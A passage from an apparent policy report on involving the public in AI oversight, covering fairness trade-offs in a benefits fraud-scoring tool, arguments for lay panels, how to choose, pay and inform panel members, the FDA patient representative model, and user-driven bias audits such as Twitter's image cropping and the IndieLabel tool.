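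Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which condition to give up, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In the table, for example, moving from the original setting to fewer flags in Group A would spare 75 honest households but let through 300 more wrongful claims, or four for each household spared. An analyst can estimate how much money the claims would cost and how long the households would wait for their rent, but someone still has to decide whether sparing the households is worth missing the claims. Equal risk is not enough to decide this, because the table's last row equalises the risk by harming 120 more people in Group B and helping nobody in Group A.

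Experts still have much to do before anyone reaches that question. For example, they would have to check whether the gap between 500 and 200 partly reflects whom investigators chose to look at in the past.

The main danger in handing value choices to the public is that majorities will override minorities. If Group A made up a tenth of the city, a panel of fifteen that mirrored the population would include one or two of its members. The rest might readily accept a 20% risk that they would never face. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* criticises a "homogenizing" idea of democracy in which the majority's values become the true ones and dissenters have to go along. In the study by Dong and colleagues, claimants made up about a fifth of the representative American sample and differed from non-claimants by 5.9 points on average, so the combined average was 1.2 points from the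 non-claimants' view and 4.7 from the claimants'. An office that followed public opinion would therefore mostly be following the views of people who do not claim benefits.

Anti-discrimination law can rule out some settings whatever a panel prefers. An office can also give the people most at risk extra seats, or publish their answers separately. The supplier's default threshold already favours someone, so leaving the public out does not make the choice neutral. These replies are convincing, but they narrow the argument's conclusion. They support a panel that must hear from the minority and give reasons, and they count against setting thresholds by opinion poll.

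The argument also stops short of requiring lay reviewers. It shows that statisticians should not choose alone, and elected councillors could choose instead.

### Legitimacy

1. People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.
2. Decisions about some AI systems significantly affect their decision subjects.
3. Elections and existing procedures give those people little say over such decisions.
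4. Therefore, they should have some further way to take part.

Democratic theorists call the opening premise, that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is for letting people shape their lives together with others who depend on the same decisions, since without a say they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

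In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini compares the all-affected principle with two alternatives. The all-subjected principle gives a say to those who are subject to a decision, and the affinity principle gives it to those who share national, social or cultural ties. These principles can lead to different panels for the benefits tool. A late payment affects an applicant's landlord, but the landlord is not subject to the office's ruling. A foreign applicant is subject to the ruling but might be excluded for lacking national ties. *Who Should Decide?* concludes that neither of the two leading principles, all-affected and all-subjected, works in every case.

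It is also hard to decide who counts as affected. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that the only coherent version of the principle is the philosopher Robert Goodin's, which gives a say to almost anyone a decision might affect. That version can no longer pick out a group of decision-makers, which was the principle's original purpose. The paper adds that if people get a say because of their interests, it is far from obvious that everyone's say should be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby accept that people's say may be unequal and defend weighting votes proportionally. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* answers critics who find the principle unworkable by treating it as a claim about who deserves to be included, which institutions can satisfy in different ways.

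These difficulties matter less for an advisory panel than for a country drawing up its electoral roll. The office can recognize that applicants have more at stake than most taxpayers, and reserve seats for them, without identifying every affected person.

People who deserve a say may still use it badly, so advocates also have to argue that ordinary citizens are competent. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, is one of the best-known defenders of this view. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay of August 2026, proposes a worldwide consultation on AI, followed by online deliberation and citizens' assemblies. One reason it gives for the slower stages is that a wider range of minds will catch what a narrower one misses. Probability gives this idea some support. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing a fault, and their chances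 are independent, at least one of them will notice it 78% of the time. If they share the same training and blind spots, the figure stays at 40%. But there is no gain when no member has any chance of seeing the fault, as with a bias that only appears in the full dataset. A group can also ignore the one person who noticed. Landemore's case for competence is most persuasive on questions where ordinary experience is relevant, such as how to handle AI's effects on the distribution of wealth and opportunity, an example Landemore gave in 2023.

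An objection that is harder to answer is that elected bodies already have a mandate. Voters chose the city council and can remove it, but nobody elected a panel of fifteen residents. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that the call for broad and direct participation in governing AI rests on weak grounds, and he would rely on existing political institutions instead. If those institutions work badly, the natural remedy is to improve them.

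Landemore disagrees. In an October 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, she discussed why elected officials, technical experts and companies should not decide AI's purpose and limits alone. In the benefits example, the council has only a weak mandate to set a risk threshold, because residents vote once every few years on housing, roads and schools together, and some of the foreign applicants may have no vote. A company that operates such a system may have no electoral mandate at all. In 2019 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn, told tenants that facial recognition would replace their keys. Gilman recounts that the tenants feared the system would make more errors with women and people of colour, and that the landlord would use its data to evict them. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.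 Their success partly supports Himmelreich's view, since they used an existing legal procedure, but they had to fight for a hearing that the landlord could have offered at the start.

A panel can report to councillors without competing with them, since they keep the power to decide and gain evidence they would otherwise lack. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends placing rule-making for AI in venues that a community already recognises as authoritative. It also asks for rules with public authorship, reasons addressed to the people concerned and a credible second look at decisions. Himmelreich's objection is therefore a good one against a panel that would replace an elected body, but much weaker against a panel that advises it. Even an advisory panel is temporary, however. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers have paid too much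 attention to short-lived assemblies and should study the enduring publics that shape collective behaviour. A tenants' association, for example, will still exist later, when the office has to explain a failure to act.

Relying on volunteers also weakens any claim to speak for the people affected. Gilman notes that people who attend public hearings tend to have more money and education than those who work odd hours, hold several jobs or look after children. Most of the leading AIDS activists Epstein studied were white, middle-class, well-educated men. One activist later said, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Landemore admits that an online consultation with an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. Later correction does little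 for the people excluded in the meantime. Choosing members by lottery, known as sortition, is a better answer, provided that the organisers also pay members and make it possible for them to attend.

### Independence

1. Reviewers who depend on an operator for work have a reason to report what it would like to hear.
2. Lay people seldom depend on it for work.
3. Therefore, they will report faults more freely.

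A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the opening premise unusually good support. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, in which factories had to use auditors they neither chose nor paid directly. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their emissions. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the study, audits were 80% more likely to give a falsely favorable picture when the factory selected and paid the auditor.

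The experiment by Duflo and colleagues gives less support for involving the public, because both groups used professional auditors. Changing the auditors' incentives led to better reports without any lay participation. An operator's critics could therefore ask for the same reform in AI auditing without asking for public involvement.

A defender of panels can reply that a city could appoint a panel now, while reforming the market for audits usually takes a law. A panel member who serves once and returns to another job has no future contract to protect, but members chosen by the operator may hope to be invited again. People affected by the system's decisions can also depend on the operator more than any consultant does. An applicant who criticises the benefits office may worry about her rent money, whereas a consultancy that loses the contract has other clients.

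Amateurs can be influenced too. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had fundamentally co-opted the AIDS activists, even as the two groups' views converged. But in American rule-making, Cohen and colleagues report that companies routinely use participatory procedures for their own ends, that some comments apparently from ordinary people repeat an industry's messages, and that industries sponsor organisations that pose as grassroots movements. Of the four arguments, independence is the weakest for using lay reviewers in particular. It is a better argument for having someone other than the operator select and pay the reviewers, whether they are residents or engineers.

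### Greater trust and better systems

Participation can build trust or produce better systems without doing both, though supporters often present these as a single benefit. If the benefits office invited a panel and publicized it in its newsletter but left the tool unchanged, residents might trust the office more while the same 600 households received wrongful flags. If the office quietly corrected the ten-day deadline on a panel's advice, applicants would be better off, but public trust might not change.

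Survey experiments mostly measure trust and acceptance. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* reports two such experiments, with more than 3,000 people in samples representative of the German population. Participants repeatedly chose between two versions of an algorithm, or no algorithm. The versions differed in cost, transparency, stakeholder involvement and the share of burglaries or skin cancers they predicted. Involving stakeholders made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but accuracy mattered most. In the first experiment, participants preferred a system that predicted 10% of burglaries, with no transparency or stakeholder involvement, to no system. They valued giving the police insight into how the system worked about as much as predicting another 4.5% of burglaries.

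The article calls such gains in accuracy small, but that is debatable for the burglary tool, since going from 5% to 10% doubles the number of burglaries predicted. When the tools already detected 85% to 95% of cases, participants would give up more than six percentage points of accuracy for some transparency.

Participants in the first experiment also did not clearly distinguish between asking stakeholders for their opinions and asking for their consent, which are far apart on Arnstein's ladder. If the public approves of both equally, an operator has little reason to give up any power, and participation-washing may win as much approval as real participation.

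American evidence points towards a more personal kind of involvement. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 adults to judge five proposals each for using algorithms in government programmes. The researchers had expected stakeholder engagement to make the proposals more acceptable, but in their conclusion they instead single out an explanation of the decision, proper notice, a chance of a hearing and supervision by a human. All of these help an individual with her own case, and an office could provide them without a panel. In the British study by Dong and colleagues, however, telling participants about a procedure for contesting an unfair rejection made no detectable difference to their preferences.

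Perhaps the hardest test of a process is whether people who lose still accept it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected people's personal experiences of policy issues. Participants who explored a display of these experiences alongside predicted support for the policies rated the process as more legitimate and reported more trust. This is encouraging for panels that publish their members' stories, but the experiment tested one particular display in a small sample, and taking part in a review involves more than hearing other people's experiences.

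Involving the public does not ensure that everyone will accept a process. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) studied four ways for a social media platform to decide what to remove: paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and "digital juries" of users. Its results suggest that expert oversight and multiple perspectives can make a process seem more legitimate, but that when users strongly disagree about the content, platforms may struggle to find any process they all accept.

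None of these experiments measured whether an AI system became more accurate or treated people better. Landemore cites a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans made a model less biased in some areas. There is broader evidence from environmental policy, where American agencies have had to consult the public for decades. Gilman cites a 2008 review for the National Academies, which found that participation is on average associated with better results in quality, legitimacy and the capacity to make decisions. An agency that consults people well may also do the rest of its work well, so the association does not prove that participation caused the better results. Gilman adds that results depend on how carefully the agency runs the process, and that a badly designed process can leave people more distrustful than before.

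## How is a user panel chosen, informed and run?

Much of a panel's value depends on choices its organisers make before it meets. The benefits office could make a panel ineffective without pressuring any member. It could ask about the wording of the letter but never about the tool, fill the seats with residents who have never claimed a benefit, or let the supplier alone inform the members.

### The question

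Members can settle a narrow question in a day, such as whether the letter makes clear what an applicant has to do, and the office can act on their answer within a week. But asking only that takes for granted that the office should use the tool. If the organisers ask whether the office should score applications at all, members can reject the idea, though they need more time and may give a vaguer answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders accept claims about AI's public benefit at face value, and plan how to introduce a system before deciding whether using it is appropriate. Organisers who let a panel discuss only the letter would repeat that mistake.

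For the benefits tool, a reasonable compromise would be to ask the panel whether the office should renew the contract and on what conditions, and to let members add their own questions. A city council committee should approve the wording, because the office's project team has a stake in the answer.

### Users, decision subjects or citizens

Who sits on the panel should depend on the question it is asked. Investigators can tell whether the tool's scores help them or merely add work. Applicants know what happens after the letter arrives. Other citizens can say less about either point, but they have a fair claim to be heard on how many honest households the office may inconvenience to recover a given sum.

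A mixed panel lets these groups hear one another, which is useful when their interests conflict, but it can also discourage some members from speaking. An applicant may hesitate to describe a missed deadline in front of an investigator who could handle her next claim. The groups could meet separately and exchange written findings before meeting together, and an outside facilitator could keep applicants' names from the office.

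### Lottery, open application or nomination

Organisers can find members by advertising for volunteers, by asking community groups to nominate people, or by sortition, a lottery that usually includes quotas. Advertising is cheap and attracts people who care about the subject, but it favours those with free time and strong opinions. *Democratising AI* (2023) recommends sortition partly to counter this self-selection. It describes a small group, chosen by lottery to resemble the affected population, that hears from experts and interested parties before deliberating.

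Most lotteries of this kind first invite people at random, then draw the panel from those who reply. Suppose the city sends invitations to 5,000 random addresses and 150 people volunteer. Benefit claimants make up 20% of residents but only 15 of the 150 volunteers, because many are too busy or too wary of the office to answer. A simple draw for fifteen seats would give claimants one or two. With a quota, the organisers draw three members from the 15 claimants and twelve from the other 135 volunteers, so the panel has the same share of claimants as the city. Each claimant who volunteered then has a 20% chance of a seat, and every other volunteer has about a 9% chance.

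Quotas can only correct for characteristics that the organisers measure, so the three claimants may still trust the office more than the claimants who threw the invitation away. The address list can also exclude people. An electoral roll would leave out many foreign residents, and any list of homes would leave out homeless people, who are among the most likely to need housing support. The office could reach applicants better by posting invitations to everyone who applied last year, with replies going to an independent organiser.

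Community groups can reach people who never answer official letters. The organisers of the People's Panel for AI in Greater Manchester gave talks about AI in community centres and recruited panel members there (Crockett, Latham and colleagues, *Building Trust*, 2023). According to Manchester Metropolitan University, the project aimed to involve traditionally marginalised people. But this method favours people who already belong to a group or know its staff. A tenants' association might also nominate its most loyal members, or those most certain of their views. Recruiting through several groups that disagree with one another would reduce this risk.

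### Size

If a fault affects 2% of the population, each randomly chosen panel member has a 98% chance of being unaffected, so a panel of n members includes at least one affected person with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The chance of including at least two also matters, because the rest of the panel may dismiss a single person's story as bad luck.

| Members | At least one affected | At least two affected |
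|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 2% |
| 15 | 26% | 4% |
| 30 | 45% | 12% |
| 149 | 95% | 80% |

These figures are upper limits on the chance that the panel will learn of the fault through its members' experience. If affected members both recognise the fault and mention it only half the time, the chance for a panel of fifteen falls from 26% to 14%.

Many faults are rarer than 2%. If the invented city has 200,000 adults and the tool wrongly flags one adult in each of 600 households, the fault affects 0.3% of adults. A random panel of fifteen would have about a 4% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance would require almost 1,000 members. At €600 each, even 149 members would cost €89,400 in fees, compared with €9,000 for fifteen. They would also have to split into many small groups to hold a conversation.

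Changing where the names are drawn from is a much cheaper way to include wrongly flagged people than enlarging the panel. Wrongly flagged households make up 6% of the year's 10,000 applicants, so a panel of fifteen drawn at random from the applicants would have about a 60% chance of including at least one. The organisers can guarantee five such members by reserving seats for them.

A useful rule is to multiply the panel's size by the share of people affected by a fault. If the result is at least three, a random panel will very probably include someone who has met the fault. If it is well below three and the panel's task is to find faults, the organisers should deliberately recruit affected people. For a panel of fifteen, this applies when the affected group is smaller than about a fifth of the population.

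Reserving seats for wrongly flagged people means that the panel's votes no longer indicate what the public thinks. Suppose 80% of wrongly flagged people and 30% of other residents want the office to drop the tool. Citywide support is then 30%. On a panel that reserves five of its 15 seats, expected support is 47%, because a group that makes up 0.3% of adults holds a third of the votes. The office could not honestly cite the panel's vote as evidence that the city was almost evenly divided.

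This loss is smaller than it sounds, because fifteen people are a poor opinion poll however the organisers choose them. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way on an evenly split question. A small random panel does offer some protection against the suspicion that somebody picked the members to get a particular answer. The organisers can keep some of that protection by holding a lottery within each group, announcing the number of reserved seats in advance and publishing each group's votes separately. If the office needs to know what the public as a whole would accept, it should also commission a survey or a much larger assembly.

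### Pay and access needs

People who can give up four working days without pay are an unusual group, so not paying members would make a panel chosen by lottery less representative. Paid members may feel obliged to whoever pays them, but a flat fee from the council's budget, paid regardless of what the panel concludes, would largely avoid this.

The fee can also cause problems that a salaried organiser might not foresee. If the benefits rules count it as income, €600 could reduce a claimant's housing support or trigger the kind of income correction that raises the tool's score. The office should settle in writing how the fee will be treated before it invites anyone. Some members will need an interpreter, childcare, a step-free room or sessions outside their shifts. The office should ask about these needs on the application form, because by the first morning those with the greatest difficulty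 may already have stayed at home.

### Teaching, and who picks the teachers

Members need to know what a risk score is before they can question one. Crockett and colleagues report that panel members in Greater Manchester completed two days of training. The first day covered data, how a model learns patterns from it, bias, the law and consequence scanning, a technique in which people list a product's possible effects, intended or not. On the second day, members practised consequence scanning, learned a method for judging possible harms, and held a mock panel.

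Such training gives people a vocabulary and some confidence. It may also teach them to look where experts already look, as happened to some of the AIDS activists Epstein studied. The organisers could guard against this by having members write down what they notice about the letter and the application form before the first lesson.

The choice of speakers can bias a panel more than the choice of members. The supplier's engineers know the tool best but also have the most reason to defend it. If the office picks every speaker, it can present its own view as background knowledge, even if nobody lies. An organiser could ask the supplier and a claimants' advice centre to name one speaker each, appoint an independent statistician to check both presentations, and let the members choose the remaining speakers once they know what they still need explained. Letting members choose gives them some control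 over what they learn, but it takes time because good speakers are seldom free at a few days' notice.

### Access to the system

A demonstration by the supplier is the easiest form of access to arrange but the least informative, because the supplier selects the cases. Members who use the live system can try inputs that nobody rehearsed. They could talk to a chatbot as they normally would or, with the benefits tool, change one answer on an invented application and see whether the score changes.

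Test results are useful for finding faults that no member has met, provided that someone independent explains the results. Members also need case files, and how the files are selected matters more than how many there are. Forty flagged applications would include about thirty from wrongly flagged households, while forty applications chosen at random would include two or three. Interviews with staff fill in what the files leave out, such as how long a document waits on someone's desk. The panel should be able to call people back when an answer raises a new question.

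Drug regulation offers a useful precedent for sharing confidential material. The FDA formally appoints patients and screens them for conflicts of interest before giving them access to confidential information.

### Individual ratings or group deliberation

Panel members can score the same cases separately on the same scale, or discuss them together. Separate scores are quick and easy to compare, and no member can dominate them. They can show, for instance, that eleven of fifteen people misread a deadline. Discussion can show why they misread it, and it lets members share what they know, as when someone who has worked in a bank explains why a statement takes three weeks. But a confident speaker can sway the group, and members who privately disagree may go along.

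Averaging members' ratings is a bad way to look for rare faults. If fourteen members rate a problem's seriousness as 2 out of 10 and the one member who has suffered from it rates it 10, the average is about 2.5, and the problem will probably be left off the list. To find such faults, an organiser should keep every reported fault until someone has checked it, however few members noticed it.

Individual rating and group discussion work well in sequence. Members can rate the cases alone, discuss them, and then rate them again, and the organisers can publish both sets of ratings. If nine members find a letter unfair at first and fourteen do after the discussion, readers can see that it changed some members' minds. They still have to judge from the members' recorded reasons whether the change was an improvement.

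### A worked example: the People's Panel on AI

The British campaign organisation Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI in 2023. This panel was separate from the one in Greater Manchester. Its 12 members followed the AI Fringe, a series of public events that accompanied the British government's AI Safety Summit. The project took six weeks from design to delivery. Members spent more than 15 hours learning and more than 8 deliberating, and they produced seven recommendations.

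The panel took six weeks, which is a good answer to the complaint that public participation is too slow for AI, at least for a panel this small. Many operators take longer to agree a contract. Members spent roughly two hours learning for each hour deliberating, which was sensible for people new to the subject.

The panel worked quickly, so members had little more than an hour of deliberation for each recommendation, which left little time to test a proposal against objections or redraft it. Twelve members are few enough for everyone to speak, but a random group of that size would have only a 22% chance of including someone affected by a fault that affects 2% of people. Because the panel considered AI in general, it had no particular operator's files to read or staff to question about them. Its design suits questions about what the public wants from AI much better than a search for faults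 in one system.

Later panels have run longer. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* involved a People's Advisory Panel for about a year. The panel's organiser writes that it and another panel led to "tangible improvements" in the research programmes they advised. This is a self-assessment, and a research programme that has asked for advice is more receptive to it than an operator whose product is under review.

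### Recommendations and the duty to respond

A panel can give a verdict, a list of faults or a set of recommendations. A verdict is easy for the press to report but hard for an engineer to use. A list of faults helps the engineer but may not settle whether the office should keep the tool. For the benefits tool, the most useful report would contain both, along with any minority view. Its recommendations should be specific enough for an outsider to check, such as giving applicants 28 days to send a bank statement rather than "improving communication with applicants".

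The operator should promise to respond to the panel's recommendations before it recruits any members, because its bargaining position changes once it has received the panel's criticism. A workable rule would give the operator 60 days to publicly accept or reject each recommendation. It would name a responsible person and a completion date for each one it accepted, and explain each rejection with reasons that address the panel's evidence. The panel would meet again after a year, with its fees already in the budget, to compare what the operator promised with what it did.

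Operators can reasonably object to making a panel's recommendations binding, because the panel may misunderstand a technical constraint, ask for something unlawful or overlook a burden on people outside the panel. If the office is only required to respond, it can reject such recommendations, though it can also reject good ones.

European law requires much less. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation that assesses the impact of risky data processing must seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". *Participatory AI* (2025) says this wording leaves the organisation considerable room for interpretation, but that the clause could also be a foundation for stronger participation. Even on a generous reading, the clause does not require the organisation to publish a response to the views it collects.

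### The participation ledger

A public promise can also lapse without anyone deliberately breaking it. The supplier may fix a fault in March and reintroduce it with an update in October, after the panel has disbanded and the manager who handled the fault has left. To prevent this, *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a structured record that links what participants reported to what the operator changed, and links both to a test that anyone with access can repeat.

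For the panel's finding about shift workers, the process would run as follows.

1. The organisers record the finding, the contributors' roles, their pay, and what they have agreed that others may do with their contribution.
2. The supplier changes the tool and links the change to the finding.
3. The panel and the supplier agree on a test, with fixed inputs, an expected result and a way of measuring it.
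4. The supplier runs the test on the old and new versions, and again on every later version, and adds each result to the record.

The test might use 200 anonymised applications and a copy of each that differs only in having six routine corrections to the applicant's income. The panel and the supplier could agree that the tool may flag at most two more copies than originals. Suppose the old version flags 16 originals and 30 copies, and the repaired version flags 16 and 17. If a later update flags 16 and 27, it fails, and the office learns of the problem before any applicant receives a letter.

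Some tests need human judges. Mushkani gives the example of an image generator, for planning consultations, that leaves out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The test would be a set of prompts and a scoring guide that people could apply to the images from each new version.

Mushkani adds two devices that give participants more than a record. A "capability voucher" lets an authorised community representative ask the operator to pause a function, or to release it only once it has passed certain tests. "Participation credits" recognise contributors when their work proves useful again, for instance when a test catches a returning fault. Operators can choose to convert these credits into payment. Neither device binds the operator unless the operator adopts it or writes it into a contract. For example, residents could use a voucher to stop the benefits office from using an update only if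 the office had agreed in advance to obey it.

Mushkani examined public documents from four urban AI projects that had involved residents. Three clearly described how they recruited participants, but only one stated its terms of pay. None fully explained its consent and privacy terms. None explicitly linked participants' contributions to particular changes in the system, so participants could not have learned from these documents what became of their suggestions. Projects may do more than they publish, so this is evidence only about their documentation.

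The ledger is still a design. Mushkani checked that software could store and validate sample entries, but did not report using it with a working public system. A detailed record of who complained could expose participants to surveillance, and people might submit poor tests to collect credits. Operators might also fill in every field while keeping all the power. Even with better software, some findings could not be turned into tests. A test can check whether corrections to income raise the score or how long a deadline is, but not whether a family should go without rent money during an investigation. An office that answered only the testable findings would miss the panel's most important ones.

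### Patients at the FDA

The FDA has given lay people a regular place in technical review for decades. Its Patient Representative Program keeps a pool of patients and caregivers whom the agency can call on when a relevant product comes up. The agency recruits them for particular diseases as needed, and its recruitment list has included autism, haemophilia and several cancers.

Applicants must be adult US citizens with personal experience of the disease, as a patient or main caregiver. They need no scientific training, but they must know about most of the treatment options and be able to represent other patients' concerns objectively. The agency trains the people it selects and usually appoints them as special government employees, so federal ethics rules apply to them. It screens them for conflicts of interest, such as shares in an affected company, before they do any work.

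Representatives advise the FDA's reviewers directly or sit on its advisory committees alongside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. Committee meetings last one or two days. The FDA sends representatives the papers two to three weeks beforehand, and its staff answer their questions. The agency pays them for meeting time and covers travel, meals and lodging for those who live more than 50 miles away. They can vote on committees that review drugs and biological treatments, but not on medical device panels. Whether they can vote has long been up to the agency. In a 1997 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the FDA committed to adding voting patients case by case, where the law allowed it and they would benefit the committee's deliberation.

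For AI oversight, the most attractive feature of this programme is that patients join a review the regulator has to conduct anyway, and see the evidence while the decision is still open. However, they are a small minority in a body that only advises, and the agency decides when to call them. Some representatives never serve during their four-year term. Because representatives must know most treatment options, the programme also favours patients who are already partly expert and does not supply an ordinary newcomer's view.

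Anna Lenhart's memo *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, June 2026) proposes copying this approach for AI systems that help to decide matters such as jobs, housing and bail. Agencies would work through community organisations to recruit people who have experienced those decisions. For hiring software, they might work with job centres and libraries to find people who have had to get past it to obtain work. Training would cover the agency's procedures and help members feel less intimidated by academic and industry experts.

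Lenhart proposes three places for these representatives.

- The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, would consult them when it identifies a system's risks, tests the system before awarding a contract and monitors it afterwards.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would involve them in early drafts of AI standards, once it moves from general topics, such as testing methods, to particular uses, such as hiring.
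- Congress would add a flexible programme of this kind to future AI laws, and the memo supplies model wording based on a 2012 law about the FDA.

Procurement is the most promising of the three. A government buyer can refuse a product, and Lenhart expects that some suppliers would make the same changes to the products they sell to private customers. Standards would take longer to have an effect but could reach further, because regulators in many countries refer to them.

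In the memo, Lenhart also considers whether a few people can represent a whole community, and replies that patient representatives often take part in patient groups and online forums, so they can pass on other people's experiences as well as their own. This is a fair reason for an agency to use them as sources of information, but a weak one for treating their agreement as the community's consent.

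The FDA model's rule that representatives must be citizens would need changing, because it would exclude the foreign applicants whom the benefits tool wrongly flags most often. Lenhart's model wording would also need changing. It requires an agency to develop ways to "solicit the views of decision subjects" but not to respond to them, and another clause could add that duty. Lenhart does ask agencies to evaluate any pilot by its effect on final decisions as well as by the representatives' experience, which would at least show whether agencies were ignoring the representatives.

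### Stage and power in 131 projects

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, May 2026) surveys how participation in AI works in practice, using public documents to catalogue 131 projects and classify the stages at which people could take part. Many projects involved people at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
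| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

Kallina and colleagues' interviewees, who build AI systems of many kinds, mostly described outside involvement as late. Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects and included only those with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. His catalogue therefore shows that early involvement is possible, but not that it is common. Involvement is rare during training and model development, but this is less worrying than it looks, because lay people have least to add at those stages and specialists can work from a purpose and a set of tests that others helped to choose.

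The figures on power also need careful reading, because the catalogue offers few precedents for people who want a share of control over a system that a government or company already runs. Communities led 39 of the projects, but a community that builds its own translation tool has a great deal of power over that tool without overseeing anyone else's. Twenty-six projects used co-design, in which participants helped to shape the system, and 22 involved some form of participatory governance. Only six were participatory audits, and only three reached co-governance, the category whose name is closest to "partnership" on Arnstein's ladder.

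Public consultation accounted for only six projects, probably mainly because the catalogue excluded exercises that gave participants no influence over decisions. A project could qualify by documenting a way for participants to influence decisions, even if no one had shown that they changed the result. The searches relied mainly on English and German sources, and nearly half the projects were in North America or Europe. Mushkani warns against treating the collection as a census and marks 24 entries as needing further review.

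## What do lay reviewers find that experts miss, and what do they miss?

Lay reviewers have found faults that developers' tests missed, especially those that appear in everyday use or that only people who know a particular community well recognise. But they have also overlooked an error planted on a page of five search results. Most of the studies are small, and few can show how many faults participants missed, because there was no complete list of faults to check against.

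Reviewing a system involves detecting faults and judging them. A reviewer detects a fault by noticing something the system does, such as flagging shift workers more often than other applicants, and judges it by deciding how much it matters and what the operator should do about it. People who are good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other.

### Discoveries by ordinary users

The best-known discovery concerns software that Twitter used in 2020 to crop pictures automatically. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) recounts that when a student posted pictures to illustrate apparent bias in another system, Twitter's previews repeatedly showed only the white faces. Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that Twitter had tested the software for racial and gender bias before releasing it and had apparently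 found none.

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes how other users then tried different pictures and posted evidence for and against one another's theories. A single cropped picture proves little, since the software might have selected a face for its brightness or position. Many people trying their own pictures can rule out such explanations with very little effort. In 2021 Twitter held a "bias bounty", a competition to find biases in the same software, and some successful entries came from people with no expertise in machine learning.

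Hong Shen and colleagues named this kind of activity "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. Similar cases have involved image search, machine translation and personalised advertising. Participants can divide the work. Studies of how they do so distinguish exploring, inspecting, deliberating and reporting, according to Park, Barreto and colleagues in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). One person can notice an odd result, another can test it, and a third can report it to the company. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that some of these audits have led major technology companies to change their algorithms or stop using them.

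Such cases show that lay people can find faults that a company's tests missed, but not how often this happens, because suspicions that turn out to be wrong seldom become well known.

DeVos and colleagues therefore watched people search. They interviewed 23 users of everyday algorithms for about an hour each while the participants looked for harmful results in Google Images. The participants then kept a diary for 14 days, recording problems they had looked for or come across by chance. Finally, the researchers invited them to workshops to discuss some of the cases together.

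The diaries produced 160 reports with supporting evidence, covering race, gender, age, disability, religion, body type and several other characteristics. The researchers paid the 23 participants $5 per report for up to six reports each. That covers at most 138 reports, so participants submitted at least 22 without pay after reaching the limit.

Participants' own experience of social bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted what they saw, which helps explain how they noticed things that outsiders might miss. It also means that a group's blind spots depend on who is in it. Women outnumbered men two to one, even though the researchers invited every man who completed the screening form. Nobody who volunteered described themselves as "very conservative". Discussion helped participants make sense of ambiguous cases. The 160 reports describe potential harms rather than confirmed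 faults.

### How IndieLabel extends twenty ratings to a whole dataset

Someone who notices that a filter has wrongly blocked one comment might have to read and rate thousands of others to learn whether the mistake is typical. Lam, Gordon and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel to reduce this work (*End-User Audits*, 2022). They tested it on Perspective API, a program that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* have used Perspective API to moderate readers' comments.

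An audit with IndieLabel takes about half an hour and goes as follows.

1. The lay auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and acceptable.
2. The tool compares these ratings with those of the people who originally labelled the filter's training data. It can do this because the data preserves each person's ratings as well as the averages.
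3. In about 30 seconds, it trains a small model that predicts how the auditor would rate all the other comments.
4. The auditor chooses a topic, and a chart displays where the filter's scores agree or disagree with the predicted ratings.
5. The auditor reads the comments behind the disagreements, selects examples, adds an explanation and sends a report to the developer.

The tool predicts ratings by collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend products that customers with similar tastes have liked. In a simplified example with a scale from 0 to 4, the auditor's 20 ratings closely match those of one earlier rater, Ben, but not those of another, Carla. The tool might give Ben's ratings a weight of 0.9 and Carla's a weight of 0.1. If Ben rated a new comment 4 and Carla rated it 1, the auditor's predicted rating is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. If the filter being audited scored that comment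 at about 1, the chart would show it as a probable disagreement.

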